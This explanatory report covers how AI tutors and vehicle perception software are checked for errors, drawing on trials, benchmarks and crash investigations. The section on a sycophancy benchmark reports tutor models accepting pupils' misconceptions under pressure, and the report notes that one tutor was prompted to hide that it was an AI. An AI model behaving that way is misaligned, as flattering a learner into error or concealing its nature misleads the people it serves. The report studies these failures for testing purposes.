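A teacher can read an AI-written worksheet days before the lesson, but a pupil is often the first person to read a chatbot's reply. The same model may therefore need different checks for different uses.

### Which check fits which use

| Use | Ground truth | Check that fits | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared material | The textbook, or a specialist's own solution | Claim-by-claim checking, then a full read | A teacher, days before the lesson |
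| Live tutoring | The correct solution and a record of what the pupil wrote | Exact checkers that finish within seconds | A supervising tutor if there is one, otherwise only the pupil |
| Feedback on work | A model solution, the mark scheme and the student's own answer | A second model, plus samples for a teacher | A teacher, if delivery can wait |
| Grading | Marks that independent markers agree on | A confidence threshold and blind second marking | A teacher before release, the student on appeal |

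Prepared material is the easiest to make safe because even a slow check takes little time per pupil. If two teachers each spend ten minutes on a worked example that 600 pupils will use, the review takes two seconds per pupil. Four of the six software providers that Harvey and colleagues interviewed used language models to write fixed content that people reviewed before release. Many of the educators did the same in their own classrooms. They worried most about pupils using a chatbot where no teacher could correct it, for example at home.

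In live tutoring, the software has only seconds to check a reply. It has to check the reply against the conversation as well as the subject matter, since a tutor can get the algebra right and still misquote the pupil. Some of the providers capped the length of chats to make odd replies less likely, and some gave teachers access to the logs. Teachers can use the logs to correct a mistake the next day, but the pupil will already have read it.

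Feedback on finished work can usually wait a few minutes, which leaves time for a second model or a teacher to review it.

Grading software needs the most carefully prepared reference marks, because markers often disagree. A tester should have two teachers mark each sample answer separately and agree on a final mark before comparing it with the software's. The tester should count harsh and generous errors separately, since appeals correct few of the generous ones. Once the software is in use, a teacher who second-marks an answer should not see the software's mark first, because the Greek teachers described earlier stayed too close to a mark they had been shown. If 40 of 600 scripts fall within two marks of the pass line, a school could second-mark all 40 and a random sample of the rest.

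### The LearnLM trial

Google and the education company Eedi tested live AI tutoring in which a qualified teacher approved every message before the pupil saw it. Their December 2025 report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, describes a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

The pupils used Eedi's mathematics platform in their regular lessons. It sets short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again. If the second answer was also wrong, the pupil had two attempts at a new question on the same topic.

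The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive prewritten hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. The platform then randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM to each tutoring session, so the same pupil might have both on different days. In LearnLM's sessions, one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted. Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session.

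LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, along with instructions to ask guiding questions and not give the answer away. A tutor given only the question has more chances to make mistakes.

The table gives estimated success rates, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

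| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

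Both kinds of tutoring did much better than hints at correcting the immediate mistake. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted cancelled sessions. A pupil who cancelled before the tutor's first message got a hint, and the session counted as a hint. Less engaged pupils may have cancelled more often, which would make hints look worse. This is very unlikely to have affected the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, because pupils didn't know which one they would get.

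On the next unit, pupils whose tutors used LearnLM's drafts were 5.5 percentage points ahead of those with a human tutor alone. The interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The trial compared tutors with and without AI drafts, so it doesn't show how LearnLM would do by itself. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the drafts. If they used these in their sessions without LearnLM, the trial would understate the difference.

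The next-unit result covers only pupils who went on to that unit the same day. The trial did not test whether they remembered the material weeks later.

### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. Their most common reason for editing the others was pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood. After the trial, the tutors went through all 926 drafts they had changed. They found no harmful content and five factual errors:

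- One draft took the highest common factor of 6 and 9 to be 2. It is 3.
- One contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".
- One asked a pupil for "those three numbers" when there were two.
- One misquoted a pupil's answer as "certain" when the pupil had chosen "impossible".
- One gave the value of the pupil's chosen option as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The last three conflict with the conversation or the question, so a solver that checks only the mathematics would pass them. Software could catch the two misquoted answers by comparing them with the platform's record of what the pupil chose.

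Five errors in 3,617 drafts is a rate of 0.14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.32%. At that rate, 30,000 unsupervised messages would contain about 41 errors, with a corresponding interval of about 15 to 95.

However, the search for errors covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count omits any errors they overlooked in the 2,691 drafts they approved. If one in 200 of the approved drafts contained an error, there would be about 13 more errors, and the true rate would be 0.5%. Checking 600 randomly chosen approved drafts could have resolved much of this uncertainty. If that check found no errors, the rule of three would give an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 0.5% for the error rate among approved drafts.

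The definition of an error was also narrow. Tutors made about a third of their edits (roughly 310) to improve "factual or contextual clarity", but only five of all the edited drafts counted as errors. A stricter reader might have counted more.

If an explanation takes eight short messages and each has a 0.14% chance of being wrong, about 1.1% of explanations will contain at least one error. That is above the 0.6% limit used in earlier examples, although misquoting a pupil does less harm than teaching a false rule.

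These findings apply to mathematics, where questions have exact answers and the platform already has a record of common mistakes. The researchers consider the trial limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature.

### Feedback on a statistics exam

Feedback that students received without any human review had a far higher error rate. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (November 2025) covers a mock exam that 70 students took in an introductory statistics course in Munich. GPT-4 commented on their answers to 38 tasks, using the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7.0%) contained an error, which is more than two per student. The rate is dated because the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, but the pattern of errors is still useful.

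| The student's answer was | Pieces of feedback | With an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | about 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | about 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

The feedback was about four times as likely to be wrong when the student had made a mistake and needed the explanation. A developer who tests a feedback tool mainly on correct answers would miss this.

Few of the errors involved made-up information. In the worst task, the model took values from an earlier table instead of the new one and gave the wrong quartiles 34 times. In another, it misread a yes-or-no variable 30 times, treating whether a household has children as the number of children. It also told ten students that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the lecturers' solution was 30 cents. In 14 cases it displayed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different one.

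Two tasks produced 64 of the 167 errors, and fixing those errors would have lowered the error rate from 7.0% to 4.3%. A small trial run would probably have exposed the problems in both tasks. If a lecturer had read the feedback on five sample answers to each task, 190 pieces in all, they would have had at least a 94% chance of seeing each problem, because the model made errors on more than 40% of answers to these two tasks. The same check would usually miss the errors in a task that had only one or two.

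A "report a problem" button may catch errors that students notice easily, such as a rejected currency unit, but someone who knows the subject is needed to catch the plausible wrong explanations described earlier. The paper also counts ignoring the data in a task as easy to notice, but a student who has just got the quartiles wrong would struggle to dispute a second wrong answer.

Satisfaction surveys don't reveal these errors either. In the course's final survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful.

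The 7.0% figure can't be compared directly with LearnLM's 0.14%, because the statistics feedback came from an older model, ran to whole paragraphs, and was judged by reviewers who counted anything that might mislead a beginner. One researcher screened all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague rechecked only those the first researcher flagged, so the 7.0% may also be too low.

### A second model that reviews feedback

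An automatic reviewer could stop some of these errors before students see them. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, first called Dean of LLM Tutors. A tutor model drafts feedback on an assignment, and a "dean" model gives the draft 16 labels. Thirteen concern teaching quality, such as whether the feedback is specific and suggests a next step. The other three mark hallucinations that conflict with the student's work or the assignment, with the feedback itself, or with known facts. The system can then release the draft, choose a better one or send it back for a rewrite.

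To test the dean, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments that a model had written to resemble real coursework. Qian and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on some of these labels, and this version of the dean agreed best with the researchers. It matched their labels 79.8% of the time, slightly above the labellers' average of 78.3% in a separate agreement check.

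That figure covers all 16 labels, most of which have nothing to do with factual errors. On the three hallucination labels, the trained dean was right 81.3% of the time and the human labellers 89.7%. Qian and colleagues don't state its recall, but it can be worked out from the accuracy, F1 and chance-corrected agreement they report. If the test had 100 pieces of feedback with three hallucination labels each, the results for the different reviewers fit together only if 62 of the 300 labels marked a real hallucination:

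| Reviewer | Accuracy on hallucination labels | Hallucinations found (of 62) | False alarms (of 238) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 79.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on labels | 81.3% | 25 | 19 |
| o3-pro, shown examples | 86.0% | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on labels with explanations | 63.3% | 46 | 94 |

The trained dean found about 40% of the hallucinations and was barely more accurate than a reviewer that approves everything. The least accurate version in the table found the most hallucinations but also raised 94 false alarms. The comparison may favour o3-pro, because the human labellers could consult its suggestions when labelling.

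Suppose a school used the trained dean on 1,000 pieces of feedback, 70 of them wrong, the same error rate as in the statistics exam. With a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 8%, it would block 28 wrong pieces and 74 right ones. That would leave 898 pieces, of which 42, or 4.7%, would be wrong. With the more sensitive version, about 3% of the remaining pieces would be wrong, but nearly 40% of the right ones would be blocked.

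Qian and colleagues also used the trained dean to compare ten tutor models. The dean found hallucinations in 0.5% of feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.5% from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Because the dean misses more than half of hallucinations, all of these rates are probably too low, but the large gap between the two models is still a reason to distrust the cheapest ones. No students took part, so the study doesn't show whether reviewed feedback helps anyone learn.

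### When a tutor agrees with a mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic tutor accepts a pupil's mistake because the pupil wants it to. A test made only of direct questions misses this because the model never has to disagree with anyone. A tutor that correctly expands 3(x − 2) to 3x − 6 every time it is asked may still accept 3x − 2 from a pupil who insists that it was on the board.

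Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a benchmark for this, called EduFrameTrap. It uses 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including mathematics, physics and economics. In each conversation, a simulated pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the final reply counts. The pupil pushes back in one of three ways:

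- Authority: the pupil claims that their notes or teacher support them.
- Feelings: the pupil asks not to be told that they are wrong.
- Misplaced expertise: the pupil defends a beginner's mistake with a real but irrelevant idea, such as relativity in a lesson on basic mechanics.

The benchmark also varies how confident the pupil sounds. On the test portion, with about 2,260 conversations per model, both tutors gave in about 14% of the time, but under different kinds of pressure:

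| Share of final replies that accept the mistake | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced expertise | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The averages do not show the even larger differences between subjects. In economics, GPT-5.2 gave in to 28.6% of emotional appeals, and in chemistry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to 30.2% of appeals based on misplaced expertise. Both models now have successors, so developers should repeat the test with the current model in the subject it will teach.

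Automatic grading works poorly here because a reply that kindly corrects an error can look like one that kindly gives in to it. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although the final count included 322 failures among them. The researchers themselves settled all 530 disagreements between the judges and found sycophancy in 520. They also rechecked 98 replies that both judges had passed and changed ten to failures. If that share held for every reply both judges passed, the overall failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten cases.

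Kasneci and Kasneci accept that an AI tutor may soften a correction or follow a course's own conventions. They count a failure only when the tutor endorses a pupil's misconception or makes its correction less clear after the pupil pushes back. Their benchmark uses artificial conversations and doesn't measure whether these failures cause real pupils to learn less.

A tutor that contradicted every pupil would score perfectly on this benchmark. Developers should therefore also test how the tutor responds to pupils who are right and stick to their answer, like the students in Munich who were told that 0.3021 euros was wrong.

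### A release plan for an algebra tutor

Suppose a small company wants to release a chatbot that helps 13-year-olds solve linear equations, and its first customer will accept errors in at most 0.6% of explanations. All numbers in this plan are illustrative.

The company builds a test set by collecting questions from a class at a similar school, including half-finished work, common mistakes and problems with missing information. Teachers write the solutions in advance, and the developers reserve part of the set for a single final test.

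An exact checker uses a solver to compare each line of algebra with the one before. If a pupil expands 3(x − 2) = 12 as 3x − 2 = 12, the solver finds that the two equations have different solutions, 6 and 14/3. The solver can check the tutor's algebra but not a reply such as "Yes, that works too", which contains no equation. The company therefore has the tutor record a verdict, hidden from the pupil, on each line of the pupil's working, and the software compares it with the solver's verdict. If they differ, the software blocks the reply and shows a stored hint instead. A teacher still has to check that the visible message matches the hidden verdict.

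For the pressure test, teachers write 300 conversations in which a pupil defends a mistake, 100 for each kind of pressure, and read the tutor's final replies themselves. The tutor may fail at most one, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 1.6%. This test matters even if pupils seldom argue. If one explanation in 20 follows such a challenge and the tutor accepts the mistake 14% of the time, those cases alone produce an error rate of 0.7%, which exceeds the limit. In another 150 conversations the pupil is right, and the tutor must not tell any of these pupils they are wrong.

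**Teacher review.** Teachers read a random sample of explanations that passed the checker in the final test. If reviewers caught every error, the tutor could pass with up to two errors in 1,050 explanations. The company plants some wrong explanations in the sample and finds that its reviewers catch 90% of them, so they need to read about 1,170 explanations. At two minutes each, this takes 39 hours. A tutor with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass about 91% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% would pass only 39% of the time, although both are within the 0.6% limit. The company therefore needs a tutor with an error rate well below the limit before it pays for the review.

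In the pilot, about 200 pupils use the tutor for four weeks, only in lessons with a teacher in the room. They know that it is an AI and can report any message. If each pupil receives ten explanations, the tutor produces about 2,000, and teachers read a random 500 of them as they come in.

**Stopping rule.** The company writes down in advance that it will end the pilot at the third confirmed error among those 500. If the reviewers catch every error, the chance of stopping is:

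| True error rate in the classroom | Chance that the pilot stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.6% | 58% |
| 2% | 99.7% |

The pilot can reveal that the tutor makes far more errors with real pupils than it did on the test set, but it can't reliably detect a tutor that makes slightly more errors than the limit allows. The company leaves pupils' reports out of the error count because pupils report so few errors. But if the reports show that two pupils received the same wrong explanation, the company switches off that type of problem until it has found the cause.

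If a tutor fails any stage, the company sends it back to development and uses new questions in the next round of testing. The company also repeats the final test whenever it changes the model or instructions. One provider that Harvey and colleagues interviewed already had to retest its prompts and safeguards whenever the underlying model changed.

This plan covers only the tutor's explanations. If a school later wants the tutor to award marks, the company has to test the tutor's marking separately against marks that teachers agreed on.

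### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU AI Act treats four educational uses of AI as high-risk:

- deciding who is admitted to a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Software that grades exams therefore falls under the Act's high-risk rules. A chatbot that assesses pupils and uses the results to decide what they study next may too, but one that only explains algebra probably does not. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. A chatbot in any risk class must make clear to pupils that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the UK trial, LearnLM was prompted to hide that it was an AI, although the pupils had learned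 beforehand that their tutors might use AI.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in education, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

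England's Department for Education updated its *Generative AI: product safety standards* in January 2026. The standards cover content filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance, and the update extended them to pupils' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation. Under the standards, developers should test a product with a realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions before release.

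Neither the Act nor the standards set a maximum error rate for a tutor or a grader. A school has to choose its own limit and ask the supplier how many outputs it tested, which version of the model produced them, and who checked them.

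## False and missed objects in a vehicle's perception

Unlike a teacher checking AI-generated material before a lesson, a person can't review the output of a car's perception software before the car acts on it. Any check has to run on board, many times a second, without access to the right answer.

### How the software decides that something is there

Designs vary, but a typical camera or lidar system works like this:

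1. A neural network processes each image or laser scan and proposes candidate objects. For each one it gives a type, a position, a size and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Several candidates often cover the same object, so the software keeps the most confident one and drops those that overlap it heavily.
3. It discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. Tracking software matches the remaining candidates with objects from earlier frames, estimates their speed and passes the list to the planner.

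The third step trades missed objects against phantom ones. Suppose the network proposes four candidates:

| Candidate | Confidence | Really there? | Result with a threshold of 0.5 | Result with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.97 | Yes | Reported | Reported |
| Cyclist | 0.81 | Yes | Reported | Reported |
| Bridge shadow, labelled as a car | 0.62 | No | Phantom object | Rejected |
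| Pedestrian in dark clothes | 0.55 | Yes | Reported | Missed object |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for a shadow, and with a threshold of 0.7 it may miss the pedestrian and hit them. A threshold of 0.6 would produce both errors. No threshold gets all four detections right because the shadow scores higher than the pedestrian, so the developer needs a better network or more evidence.

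The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, as it did for the tutor. If missing an obstacle is 50 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. When the probability is close to that threshold, about 98% of the braking would be unnecessary. The right threshold also changes from moment to moment, because unnecessary braking does little harm on an empty road but a lot when a lorry is close behind.

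### A missed car in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a Philadelphia motorway hit a stationary car at 72 mph and pushed it into another. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the Ford's driver was impaired, was speeding through a 45 mph work zone and had probably been using her phone.

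The Ford recorded what its collision-avoidance software detected in the last two seconds before the crash. The camera system detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The NTSB thinks the radar alone probably detected the car. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but it also receives echoes from bridges and other fixed structures. To avoid braking for these structures, manufacturers may delay or rule out emergency braking when only the radar detects a stationary vehicle.

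The software required less certainty to warn the driver than to brake. It requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for her to react.

A lower braking threshold helps only if the sensors detect the obstacle early enough, and it would have made little difference in this case. Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the Ford's speed by only about 5 mph. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking nearly 60 metres away, a point it passed about 1.8 seconds before the crash.

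### Braking for nothing

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an investigation into the opposite failure, in which a truck's emergency brakes may engage with no apparent obstruction ahead. The investigation covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the fault, including 24 that involved a crash and 13 that alleged an injury. The document lists one report as fatal but puts the number of deaths at zero. The reports were still allegations when the agency moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in October 2025. The manufacturer said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and reduced the truck's speed by 5 mph.

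The trucks used braking systems from two product lines, and one of them, OnGuard, drew significantly fewer claims than the other on the same models. That suggests design makes a difference. But NHTSA doesn't report how many real obstacles each system misses, so OnGuard may brake falsely less often only because it brakes less often overall.

How dangerous a false activation is for the vehicle behind depends on how much speed the front vehicle loses. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by

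reaction time × speed lost

If a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 3 metres when the vehicle in front slows by 5 mph, 13 metres when it slows by 20 mph, and 42 metres when it brakes from 62 mph to a stop. A car following one second behind at 62 mph has a gap of only 28 metres, so it would avoid a collision in the first two cases but hit the vehicle in front in the third. A heavy lorry needs a larger gap because it can't brake as hard as a car.

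NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 Teslas with reports of sudden slowing, out of 695,000. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in their lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Investigators identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026, but noted that this didn't prove there was no defect. Most drivers cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a driverless car.

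A self-driving vehicle can brake needlessly for a real object as well as a phantom one. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox's automated vehicles had contributed to four collisions by braking hard, three of them with injuries. The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of what could trigger the braking: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crossing. The software could wrongly anticipate a collision with either of these real road users. A developer who blamed every needless stop on a phantom object would look for this fault in the wrong part of the system.

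### 18,356 simulated crossings

Investigations begin with complaints and crashes, so they can't show how often each kind of error causes no harm. Nascimento and colleagues compared six kinds of error by injecting them into a simulated car's perception.

In every run, the car approached a junction without traffic lights from 250 metres away and had to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way drove along that street at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicted when they would occupy the junction, chose the nearest gap it could reach, and adjusted the throttle and brakes to arrive on time. A run ended when the car crossed safely, collided or stopped indefinitely. The team collected 8,695 valid runs without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

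The study reports the effects of injected errors as odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one, and an odds ratio divides the odds with an injected error by the odds without one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The study's statistical tables imply that about 13 in 1,000 error-free runs ended in a collision, which gives odds of 13/987. Injecting errors multiplied these odds by 3.09, which gives about 39 collisions in 1,000 runs.

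Tripling the odds of a collision roughly triples its probability here only because collisions are so rare. If half of the error-free runs had ended in a collision, the same odds ratio would have raised the probability from 50% to 76%.

| Injected error | Effect on the car's perception | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Collisions per 1,000 runs, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 13 |
| Missed object | Hides a real vehicle | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 63 |
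| Blind region | Hides part of the view | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 60 |
| Angular drift | Rotates the positions of all vehicles | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 32 |
| Phantom object | Adds a vehicle that isn't there | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 28 |
| Delay | Delivers the description late | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 23 |
| Linear drift | Shifts the positions of all vehicles | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 19 |

Linear drift had no statistically significant effect, but it had the fewest runs, and its interval includes a doubling of the odds. The intervals for missed objects and blind regions overlap almost completely, so it's unclear from the study which is worse.

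The paper's wording can mislead readers who skip the tables. Its abstract singles out delay and drift as examples of dangerous errors, although missed objects and blind regions had the largest effects. The text also describes some odds ratios below 1 as increases. For errors involving the third crossing car, the ratio was 0.24, so the odds of a collision fell by 76%, yet the paper says they "increased". It also reports an increase for the shorter of two delays, where the ratio was 0.65 and the result is compatible with no effect.

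Several of the averages combine harmless and dangerous settings. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. All the traffic came from the left, so a different junction might reverse this. A delay of 40 simulation cycles tripled the odds, but a 20-cycle delay made no significant difference. The overall ratio of 3.09 also depends on the mix of error types, because about 40% of the runs with errors used angular drift.

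### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated car received the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator rather than from real perception software, and the injected error was the only inaccuracy. In a real car, an injected phantom would appear among ordinary noise, and data from a second sensor might contradict it. The controller was also much simpler than one designed for public roads. Nascimento and colleagues expect the risks to change with other roads, traffic and controllers.

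The scenario is especially unsuited to comparing missed objects with phantom ones, because no vehicle followed the test car. The car couldn't be hit from behind after braking for a phantom object, and stopping forever in front of a phantom vehicle didn't count as a collision. A developer therefore shouldn't use 5.20 and 2.23 to weigh the two errors against each other when choosing a threshold.

The study's second measure of risk, the car's smallest distance from the crossing traffic, is harder to interpret. On average, this distance fell from 8.62 metres to about 7.0 metres when errors were injected, but the reduction was nearly the same at the lowest error probability, 1%, as at the highest, 50% (1.62 and 1.77 metres). If errors were the only cause, we would expect a smaller reduction at 1%. Some other difference between the runs with and without errors may be partly responsible. Nascimento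 and colleagues call the pattern unexpected and suspect that the particular scenario caused it.

The collision results were more plausible. Error probabilities of 1% and 5% made no significant difference, while 50% multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.53. Permanent errors were also worse than intermittent ones (3.86 against 2.34). This fits the earlier calculation, in which a missed frame did no harm but a two-second gap led to a crash. A check that doesn't prevent an error can therefore still be useful if it ends the error quickly.

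### Comparing camera, radar and lidar

The three main sensors have different strengths and weaknesses. A camera captures colour and detail, so it can distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, but it needs light. Lidar measures shape and distance and works in the dark. Radar captures less detail but measures speed directly and works better in fog.

Combining them can reduce missed objects, phantom objects or both, depending on the rule. The table assumes that the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of real objects and accept 1% of false candidates, that the radar misses 10% and accepts 2%, and that the sensors make errors independently:

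| Rule | Real objects missed | False candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1% |
| Camera or radar | 0.5% | 3% |
| Camera and radar | 14.5% | 0.02% |
| Any two of camera, radar and lidar | 1.2% | 0.05% |

With two sensors, the developer must still choose whether to accept more false objects or more missed ones. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which reduces both errors. Real systems usually weigh the sensors' confidence instead of counting votes, but their developers face the same choice when only one sensor reports an object. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software behaved much like the "camera and radar" rule.

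In that crash, combining camera and radar data produced a detection 0.4 seconds before impact, but the car needed one at least 1.8 seconds before. Ford told the NTSB that it doesn't expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. The car had done well in the standard tests, but the fastest test with a stationary vehicle was at about 50 mph.

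Tesla, by contrast, removed radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the complaints and field data on phantom braking matched this change. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline probably exaggerates the improvement, because complaints had surged with publicity about the investigation. The figures also can't show whether the updates made the software miss more real obstacles.

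As with a tutor's checks, independence is the weak assumption. Some conditions impair several sensors at once:

- Heavy rain, snow, fog and road spray scatter both the light that reaches a camera and the laser pulses of a lidar. Very heavy rain also weakens radar.
- Mud, ice or wet snow can cover sensors that are mounted close together.
- A parked van blocks the view of every sensor on that side of the car.
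- An overloaded processor or a faulty clock affects the data from all of them.

A developer should therefore count joint misses in these conditions, not only on clear days.

### Tracking and physical plausibility

Tracking can reduce both errors with a single sensor. Suppose the software detects a real object in 90% of frames and a phantom in 1%, and reports an object only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames. If frames were independent, it would report 99.1% of real objects and one in 100,000 phantoms.

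In practice, phantoms, like misses, tend to occur in consecutive frames, so this rule removes fewer of them. It also delays the car's response to real objects. At ten frames a second, the third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 72 mph travels over six metres. A developer can shorten the wait for objects that are close or directly ahead, but this causes more phantom braking.

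Tracking software can continue to follow a hidden object, such as a cyclist behind a bus, by estimating its position from its last known speed. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2024) includes this memory for hidden objects among the basic abilities a perception model needs. But if the first detection was false, the same memory may cause the car to keep braking for an object that was never there, even after the sensor signal has gone.

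Physical plausibility checks reject detections that break simple physical rules. If software places a car 40 metres ahead in one frame and 25 metres ahead in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car would be approaching at 540 km/h, so at least one position is wrong. If the software mistakes a shadow for an object, lidar can confirm that the road there is flat. A parking camera's software once drew a giant fly, an error that any distance sensor would have exposed because nothing that size was near the car.

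Plausibility checks can also flag real objects as false. A mattress falling from a lorry, for example, appears suddenly, moves strangely and doesn't belong on a road. When an object fails a check, it is therefore safer for the software to lower its confidence in the detection or slow the car than to delete the object from its list.

### Recognising when the input can't be trusted

All the checks so far examine objects that a sensor has reported, so they are of little use when an object is missed. If low sun dazzles the camera, the network may propose no candidate for the car ahead. There is then no low confidence score to notice, and the output looks the same as it would for an empty road.

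The vehicle therefore needs a monitor that checks the input itself. For a camera, it can measure how many pixels are saturated, how much contrast remains and how far ahead lane markings are visible. To detect unfamiliar scenes, the software can compare the network's activations with those from its training images and raise an alarm if none are similar. It can also run several separately trained networks and check whether they disagree, much as one can sample several answers from a language model to detect a guess.

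These monitors involve a similar trade-off between slowing down for every unusual lorry and missing rare events. Sathyam and Li note that specialised perception models often perform much worse on such events.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's supervised driving system in conditions such as glare or airborne dust and mist. The system is supposed to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to recognise the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. NHTSA also describes crashes in similar conditions in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

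Tesla has since developed an improved monitor, which it concluded might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This suggests that the update leaves much of the problem unsolved, but three in nine is not the monitor's recall, because the sample includes only crashes and omits drives on which a warning came in time. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage.

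A developer who tests such a monitor should record both whether an alarm comes and when. An alarm half a second before impact would count as a success in measuring recall, but it wouldn't give a driver time to brake.

### Slowing down and stopping

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has a safe response. The mildest is to drive more slowly, so that the car can stop within the distance its sensors can still cover. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

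v × t + v²/(2a)

A vehicle that can see 40 metres in fog, starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road can safely travel at up to 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. If it can see only 20 metres, the limit falls to about 39 km/h.

Slowing down reduces the risk of serious injury even if it doesn't prevent the collision. In a second fatal crash in the same report, another Mach-E hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 74 mph. The NTSB calculates that emergency braking from about 45 metres away would have reduced the impact speed to about 39 mph. According to research it cites, that reduction in speed lowers the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

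The response shouldn't be abrupt unless a collision is close, because an abrupt response to a false alarm creates the same danger as a phantom object. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise robotaxis, many of which may have been justified, and found that the vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes of unexpected braking: a wrong prediction of what a road user close behind would do, reduced sensor precision at close range, and a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise also says its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

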